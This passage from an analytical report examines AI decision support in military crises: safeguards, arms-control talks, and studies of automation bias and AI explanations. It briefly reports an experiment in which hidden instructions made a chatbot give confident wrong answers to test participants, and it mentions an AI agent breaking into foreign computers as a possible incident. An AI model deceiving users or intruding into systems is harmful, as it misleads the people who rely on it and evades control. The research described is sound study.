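Out of 100 real attacks, the first system detects 99 and the radar confirms about 89 of them. A government that waited for confirmation would fail to respond in time to about ten attacks that its software had detected. Leaders who fear a surprise attack most would find that hard to accept. They might agree more easily to a rule that requires confirmation only for the use of force and lets them raise alert levels or telephone the rival after a single warning.

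People must also be willing to believe the second source. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose reliance on a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence against the system, officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. The software was not AI, and the officials had years to reconsider. A rule about independent evidence would need to specify who must examine that evidence and what happens if it contradicts the AI system.

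The simplest safeguard is a fixed pause between a recommendation and the use of force. It gives leaders time to receive new information and change their minds. Kennedy's six days of deliberation in 1962 had this effect, though no rule required them.

A pause can help even if it lasts only seconds. At a hearing in September 2026, members of Congress heard about Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Iraq in 2004. His soldiers came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding, according to Military Times. But Ellison was close enough to see the man's face, which he could not have done from a distant command post even if he had waited longer.

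In Rosbach's results, the pathologists abandoned correct judgments about as often without time pressure as with it, so a pause may do little for an officer who has no new evidence and already trusts the machine. A pause works best when the officer has a task to do during it, such as obtaining a second film of the column. It also suits some decisions better than others, since a minister can usually delay an air strike on parked vehicles for an hour, but not a response to missiles that would land in 15 minutes.

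### National and international rules

Hurried commanders can drop a safeguard that is only good practice, so governments have tried to put some requirements in writing. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Military Times still treated it as the governing rule in September 2026.

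The directive would do little to stop the mistaken strike on the fuel trucks. The aircraft needed no autonomy, and an analyst, a headquarters and a minister all exercised judgment before it took off, but they relied on a bad label.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It covers military AI in general, not just weapons. But it has no legal force, and each state decides for itself whether its training is good enough.

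United Nations negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether those rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A five-day conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

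The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision support systems.

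Horowitz and Scharre favour confidence-building measures, steps that states take alone or together to build trust and prevent a war that nobody wants. These usually involve sharing information, giving notice of certain activities or allowing some monitoring. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to avoid dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

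The two authors want standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI systems. One danger they have in mind is that each government will shorten its testing because it expects its rival to do the same. If each could see that the other still tested its systems properly, both would have less reason to hurry.

This is hard to prove about software. An inspector can count missiles, but a government that shows its rival how it tests a warning system may also reveal how to deceive the system. Horowitz and Scharre say these measures are not a complete solution. They also note that past attempts to regulate new weapons were often poorly suited to the technology that eventually emerged, and that restraint frequently broke down in war.

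The United States and China have made the most direct attempt to deal with AI and nuclear war. Their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments nevertheless reached an accord in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

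Erskine and Miller describe the accord more narrowly, as an agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. Under such an agreement, a model could supply everything the president knows, as long as a human made the decision. A rule that kept AI out of command and control altogether would also prevent a model from helping to assess a warning for the president.

The talks then lapsed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when a powerful new Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed both governments. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The accounts published by the White House and the Chinese government were nearly identical, except that the American one used the term "super intelligence" and the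 Chinese one used "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The channel was still a plan in November. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts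 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to run the channel, each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Experts mostly expect the channel to deal with accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. Melanie Sisson, now at the Brookings Institution, says both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

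The channel would help with an intelligence error only after someone had found the error, because a government that believes its own false warning does not know it has anything to report. After a mistaken strike, the attacker could use the channel to explain the mistake before the rival retaliated. The explanation would be more convincing if the attacker had kept records of the faulty label and everyone who approved it, so provenance records are useful between enemies as well as within a staff.

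### Approval at machine speed

All these safeguards assume that the person who approves a recommendation has a real chance to reject it. Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, doubted this. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Someone who supervises several systems may lack the time or information to challenge them, yet still be formally responsible for the result.

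According to War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran left an average of about 86 seconds for each decision. That is hardly enough time to open the footage of a target, let alone look for a second source.

However, the figure is an average for the whole force, and many people can review targets at once. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, a thousand reviews would take about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff can also review some targets before a war begins. At the campaign's average pace of 13,000 targets in 38 days, the same review would require about 14 people a day. An army that approves targets in seconds may have chosen not to assign enough reviewers.

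Extra staff would not help a president in the same way. A government makes only a few decisions about whether to use force in a crisis, so it can examine each one thoroughly. But one leader has to make them, perhaps before the other side's missiles land. The targeting figures are weak evidence about whether that leader's approval would be a formality.

The article in War on the Rocks accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up and argues that armed forces should redesign them. It also argues that allied governments should agree on which judgments people must keep. In British practice, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. The article gives the example of an enemy commander whom an army could lawfully kill, but who is also in secret ceasefire talks. Software could find him and estimate the civilian harm, but a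 person would still have to decide whether killing him was worth ending the talks.

AI could also help with the review. One proposal is a "live red team", a second system that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. In the border example, it might flag that the army holds an exercise there every autumn. This could catch mistakes that a hurried officer would miss. But if the second system uses the same model or data as the first, it may have the same blind spots. The commander might also come to trust the red team too much.

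The author also notes that, under the proposal, software may decide which options a commander sees, and that questioning the machine can use up the time it saved. After the mistaken strike in Kabul, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but they could not do this for a system whose choice of target nobody can trace. The author treats these objections as design requirements and insists that systems remain auditable. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, warned the commission that some AI systems may be hard to audit.

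A strike on the first day of the war with Iran shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. US military investigators said American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the September hearing.

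If old data about the compound caused the strike, AI might have made the mistake easier to commit by passing the target along quickly, but it might equally have prevented the mistake. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the commission that AI can detect changes in images, which would include a new wall around a school. He wants the Pentagon to review its strikes and record how often AI-assisted systems identified the right target. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to say whether AI played a part.

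Both proposals need an organisation that can carry them out. In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the money for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

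## Whether soldiers and officials over-trust machine advice

A person who reviews machine advice makes a crisis safer only by rejecting the advice when it is wrong. Psychologists began to measure how often people do this in the 1990s, as computers took over much of the work in airliner cockpits. Tests on military personnel came much later, and Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 study of West Point cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

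### Students in a flight simulator

In an experiment that military researchers still cite, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) put 80 students on a simple flight simulator and gave half of them a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

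The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail, and told them the gauges and map were always right. The aid then failed 12 times, giving no alert for six events and making six recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They could have caught every one of these errors by checking the instruments.

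Workload does not explain the gap, because both groups had the same flying tasks. The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was about 94%. Those who felt that the aid reduced their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation cannot show which came first.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The article's abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that was true only of those 12 events.

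Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each kind of error costs:

11.2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.8

If an error made when the aid fails does more than 1.8 times the harm of a routine miss, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a command post the difference in harm could be far larger, because a false report of an attack can do much more damage than a late report about fuel.

Students have less training than pilots and less reason to care about a simulated aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots from computerised cockpits in scenarios that invited the same two kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the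 researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire.

The pilots who shut down the engine answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their decision is therefore hard to defend as a precaution.

Skitka's group then tested ways to reduce the errors on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations and told others that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each recommendation.

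Only the lesson about the errors made students less likely to follow wrong recommendations. Those who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.8 among those who were only told that they could check. The order to check on its own, the word on the screen and the second crew member made no measurable difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

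The second crew member had multiplication problems to solve during the flight, so this was a weak test of a dedicated checker. It is a fairer test of two busy officers sharing a screen, and Skitka detected no benefit from the second person.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question using a military task and a much larger group, surveying about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail.

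Participants practiced identifying five aircraft with feedback, then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received an opinion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

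Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

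Because the AI's advice was right or wrong at random, the switching rate includes both commission errors and corrections, so a switch is not necessarily automation bias. A participant makes a commission error if she correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly but changes her answer after the AI labels it an enemy. The same change would be a correction if her first answer were wrong and the AI were right.

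It is also hard to say how much switching would have been right. On average the advice was worthless, but participants had no way to know that, and many had just read that the adviser had been extensively tested. They also had little reason to trust their own judgment, since during practice, with no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task and believes the adviser is good would be sensible to follow it.

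So the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people who know AI well judge it better, or only that they like it less. One result favours the first explanation. Among participants with poor practice scores, some switches fixed a wrong answer and others spoiled a right one. The share of these switches that fixed an answer rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

However, the high end of the curve is based on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI knowledge correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers also did not assign participants' backgrounds in AI, so people who had one may have differed in other ways that the analysis did not capture.

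Participants also switched more often when they read that the adviser had been well tested, but the description of the algorithm made hardly any difference to people with little trust in AI in general. A label showing a system's tested error rate might therefore have little effect on the officers who most need persuading. When the algorithm and the analyst were both still in training, participants followed the algorithm more often.

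### West Point cadets

Soldiers might defer to machine advice more than civilians do, because their work rewards speed and they learn to rely on equipment, or less, because they train for decisions that can kill people. Kahn and colleagues tested both ideas by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

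The main analysis covered only trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the young civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

A second pair of figures from the same study is about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The reason is mostly the choice of denominator. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right, and about half of the trials were of that kind. If half are removed, the calculation becomes:

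20 ÷ 258 ≈ 8% for cadets, and 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18% for civilians

The published figures also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. They are the better guide to what happens when the software makes a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They take this as a sign that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figure is doubtful because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include other trials. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which half were easy and 44% came with AI advice, so about 519 were easy rounds with advice. The analysis has 516 trials, and it should have far fewer if it kept only the disagreements.

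A cadet who answered "enemy", heard the AI agree and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice, which would greatly inflate the figure for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues caution that people who refuse to switch may be confident in their own answer rather than distrustful of the machine.

The same problem would make automation bias look smaller than it was, because people whose first answer was wrong had no correct answer to abandon. As a rough estimate, if first answers were correct as often as in the practice rounds (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets would have abandoned a correct answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%. This correction would widen the cadets' advantage.

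### What might explain the difference

Kahn and colleagues suspect that training made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and combat decisions, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. They were also more enthusiastic about its uses. Yet more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians were clearly more likely to agree than disagree.

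However, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors once the analysis accounted for the person's group. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed people should have resisted wrong advice more often. The analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. Practice scores did not predict errors either, which makes it less likely that cadets resisted the AI just because they were better at recognising aircraft.

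The cadets' response to testing looks more like calibrated trust. Across all the rounds, they switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two, switching 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. The Army wants cadets to pay attention to testing, but doing so brought no benefit in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was as unreliable as the other one. An armed force that oversold a poor system could mislead its most conscientious officers in the same way.

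The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is true, but such knowledge may still affect the decision to trust an algorithm. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy, where students were offered a very small amount of course credit and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

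The study could not test whether the pressures of battle make soldiers more willing to trust faulty advice, although Defense One (2026) presented it that way. The cadets were timed, but they faced no danger or fatigue and had no superior waiting for an answer. They also had no chance to make omission errors, such as missing an enemy aircraft that the software failed to mark, because in rounds without advice they gave one answer and moved on.

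### What senior officers say they trust

The cadets will join the Army as second lieutenants, far below anyone who briefs a president. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers closer to that level. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer read nine versions of a story in which the US Army used a new AI system in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in the system in each version. The versions differed at random in nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust while the others vary.

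In the war college survey, officers' trust averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also preferred systems that left people some control and were subject to international rules. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes, by about 0.07. Lushenko (2024) had written in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of working alongside such machines, but even the least precise systems in the survey scored above the middle of the scale.

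Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, contrary to some scholars' claims. His results show that officers draw sensible distinctions when they think about trust in general. But he did not test whether they would reject a wrong recommendation, and the airline pilots with the false fire warning also held sensible views that they failed to act on. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust.

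The officers' preference for using AI in intelligence work is the most important result for crises, because they may be most comfortable with AI where its mistakes are hardest to see. However, the survey's scenarios were about weapons and casualties in a war already under way. None involved an officer reading a machine's warning and deciding what to tell the president.

### Deference to chatbots

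A language model can give staff a fluent argument on almost any question, whereas an aircraft classifier gives a one-word answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school (2026), reports three experiments with 1,372 participants on how people use such a model.

The researchers adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident-sounding wrong answer to others (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

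Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people worked alone if the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong. The loss was probably smaller than the gain because many people get these puzzles wrong by themselves, so bad advice can't lower their accuracy. People who used the chatbot also felt more confident, even after it had misled them.

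Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It also fits the stricter definition of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed, since anyone could check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic. But the participants' trust was arguably reasonable, because ordinary chatbots solve such puzzles easily and the researchers had used hidden instructions to make this one much worse than its users had reason to expect. A commander could likewise be reasonable in trusting a system that had worked well until an enemy corrupted its data.

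Participants with more trust in AI were more likely to accept its errors, while those who enjoy hard thinking or are good at unfamiliar problems caught more of them. In the third experiment, 450 people received money for correct answers and immediate feedback on whether they were right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. These conditions weakened the pattern only partly, if at all. An analyst in a crisis would have a much stronger reason to be careful than a small payment, but would seldom get feedback so quickly.

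### Whether haste increases deference

The case that machine advice makes crises more dangerous relies heavily on the idea that people defer to machines more when they are hurried. Shaw and Nave expected this and tested it in their second experiment. All 485 participants could use the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle.

The time limit lowered accuracy, and participants still relied heavily on the chatbot, but this does not show that their reliance rose. For participants who received correct advice, the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying, so the advice was more useful to them under pressure.

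In the aircraft survey, participants switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result cannot separate the effects of haste and poor visibility. Relying more on an adviser is reasonable when there is less to see. Rosbach's pathologists did not give up correct judgments more often when rushed.

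The evidence that people still defer to machines under time pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that time pressure makes them defer more. Time pressure can still make a crisis worse, because it impairs unaided judgment and leaves less time to find a second source, so the same tendency to defer does more damage. These experiments also rushed participants without frightening them. A participant who runs out of time on a puzzle loses a few cents at most, and nobody knows whether an officer who expects missiles to land would keep relying on the software or stop believing it.

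### What carries over to a crisis

The aircraft task comes closest to the work of an analyst who checks labels on drone footage. In both, a person looks briefly at a picture and chooses between a few answers. But the cadets gave their own answer before they learned the AI's, while an analyst using Maven sees the label already attached to the vehicle.

That difference may matter a good deal, to judge by how often people in each experiment followed advice that was wrong.

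| Experiment | Participants | Answered before seeing the advice? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students with a cockpit aid | No | 65% |
| Shaw and Nave | People with a chatbot | No | 80% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young civilians | Yes | 18.2% |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | Yes | 8.3% |

The 80% figure comes from The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* and presumably covers only the puzzles on which people asked for help. The experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the order of the answers. For instance, the students were also flying an aircraft, and the chatbot users had chosen to seek advice. Still, it would be a mistake to quote 8.3% as the error rate of an analyst who sees the label first.

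An officer watching a warning system does a job more like that of the students who used the cockpit aid. Those students rejected about 35% of its false prompts, and students in the later study who had learned about the two kinds of error rejected 57%. In the hypothetical system with one false alarm per 1,000 peaceful days, a reviewer who rejected false alarms at the first rate would accept one about every four years, and a reviewer at the second rate would accept one about every six. The careful reviewer would accept one every 27 years.

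Those intervals are more an illustration than a forecast, because the students had to deal with an event about every 40 seconds, and an officer who sees an alarm once in three years would surely give it more attention. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators will therefore be slowest to doubt a warning system that has worked perfectly for a decade.

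The outlook for omission errors is worse. To catch a mobilisation that the software missed, the duty officer would have to look for signs of one without a prompt, and none of Skitka's remedies made people better at that. The cadets' good results are not reassuring here, because their experiment did not test for omission errors.

Higher up the chain of command, a staff officer who asks a language model to summarise a rival's intentions resembles the puzzle solvers who used the chatbot. Their added confidence is a particular worry because an officer who has accepted a wrong summary may present it to a minister with more conviction than an unaided guess, and the minister will notice only the conviction. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can verify the answer to a puzzle, while often no one can check a claim about what a foreign leader intends until it is too late. Careful thought would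 therefore protect the officer less than it protected the best puzzle solvers.

None of these experiments tested heads of government or their civilian advisers. A leader has hours or days for some decisions and can hear from people who disagree, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Such a group might catch a mistake that a student alone at a screen would miss, but it might also miss the mistake if everyone in it has read the same summary.

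Several people also handle machine advice before it reaches a leader. The experiments measured one person at a time, mostly in decisions that took seconds, so they cannot show whether the people passing the advice along would correct errors or reinforce them. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, partly to test what happens when staff are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

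## Whether opacity causes the errors and explanations cure them

The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the cockpit aid's wrong recommendations even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, so people can over-trust a machine even when they can see the information needed to check it. Opacity doesn't usually produce the wrong output either. A classifier that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers may have learned from too few pictures of trucks, and it would make the same mistake if everyone understood how it worked. Opacity matters later, because it can keep someone who checks the label from finding the flaw.

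Many researchers have hoped that software which explains its outputs would solve this. Whether it can depends partly on why the output is opaque.

### Four causes of opacity

Some models are too complex to understand. An image classifier turns the pixels of drone footage into a label through millions of small calculations. An engineer with full access could list them all and still not know why the model labelled the trucks as launchers. The remedy would be a simpler model, or a tool that estimates which inputs mattered most, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers who contributed to Erskine's report, add that as software grows more complex, people lose basic knowledge of how their systems operate.

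Secrecy is a different problem, which a heatmap would not solve. A ministry that rents a language model to summarise embassy cables may have no right to see what the company trained it on. An ally that receives a warning of an attack may lack the clearance to learn which sensor produced it. Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that let a defence department see clearly a supplier's data, training process and known limitations. For classified sources, the nearest equivalent might be a cleared inspector who examines them on the ally's behalf.

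Sometimes the information is on the screen but the user doesn't know how to interpret it. A duty officer might see "0.7" beside the label "launcher" and take it for a 70% chance of attack, when it is only the model's score for the label. Users need training to avoid this kind of mistake. Jenny Davis wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to learn the basic logic of AI, because she thinks they are better placed than technicians to judge what an output means for a decision about war.

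Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors ended up wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%.

Finally, the source of a report can get lost as people pass it on. A language model's summary might leave out that an assessment of an imminent attack depends on one drone film, and a staff officer might then paste the summary into a briefing. Everyone involved may have understood their own step, yet nobody in the minister's office can tell where the claim came from. Explaining the model would not restore the missing source. The remedy is to keep a record of sources with the text, which labelling rules would partly achieve.

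Almost all experiments on explanations study models whose reasoning is hard to trace, so they are poor evidence on whether better contracts or provenance records would prevent mistakes.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Supporters of explanations expect that people who see the software's reasons will catch its errors. For example, an analyst who learns that the software relied on the vehicles' length may remember that fuel trucks are just as long. Sceptics think that reasons make any answer more convincing, so a busy reader will agree more often whether it is right or wrong.

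Overall accuracy cannot show whether explanations help people catch a system's errors, because if the system is usually right, people who agree with it more often will score better without catching any more of its errors. The useful experiments measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a task modelled on defence work. On each of 200 missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles according to travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated its recommendation, including which environmental conditions the calculation included and their predicted effects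 on each vehicle.

With the fuller display, the students decided roughly one second faster and trusted the software more. They accepted correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice at almost the same rate.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with similar tasks and found the same pattern, along with a stronger tendency to agree with the software. In their own two experiments, which were among the six, the fuller display did not significantly improve accuracy. In both, the display showed evidence of the software's mistakes. For example, if the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but present on the map. Participants only had to compare the two to catch the mistake, but they did not reject wrong advice significantly more often.

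In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. An AI system advised them based on photographs and technical specifications, and its advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also read a written explanation. Some saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, much as a headquarters display might show separate assessments from film and radar. A fourth of the participants got both.

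| Addition to the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller display (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) | 85–87% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Written explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

These results count against the idea that giving reasons exposes errors, and only partly support the concern that reasons make errors more persuasive. Participants did not reject wrong advice less often with the fuller display. They rejected it slightly less often with written explanations, but that difference could easily be chance. The drop with separate verdicts is harder to attribute to chance.

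This happened because participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, and followed it more often when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications matched. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what participants did. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, but participants had no way of knowing this. Their inference was reasonable, since agreement between separate sources is usually a good sign. But a headquarters would show officers separate results largely so that they would stop and look when the results conflict, and these participants did not.

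Whether an addition like this is worth having depends on how often the system is right. Separate verdicts raised the acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the rejection of wrong advice by 6.1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the net effect on accuracy is

0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 ≈ +2.2 points

The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 55% of the time. In the hypothetical warning system described earlier, only 9% of peacetime alarms were real, which gives

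0.09 × 4.9 − 0.91 × 6.1 ≈ −5.1 points

Officers would presumably learn to doubt a system whose alarms are mostly false, so they would not behave exactly like people buying cars. But a display that improves decisions in a test where the system is usually right could make them worse in a job where most alarms are false.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a broader review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, also concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. However, the overall differences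 between the groups were not significant.

Explanations can also be too thin or too dense. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of 1,403 people selecting job candidates, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to use. In another study, of people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, none of several types of explanation significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations.

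The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject. Eleven of its studies come from healthcare and only five from defence and national security. Its conclusion is therefore better supported for healthcare than for defence, although the Australian experiments with uncrewed vehicles suggest that the difference may not be large.

### Conditions in which explanations helped

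*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make users consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. The first kind has been better at keeping users from following wrong advice.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice with 199 people who were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. According to Romeo and Conti, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, without making decisions worse when the advice was right. Participants liked them less because they took more effort, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. A headquarters that let its analysts choose the design they preferred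 might well end up with one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

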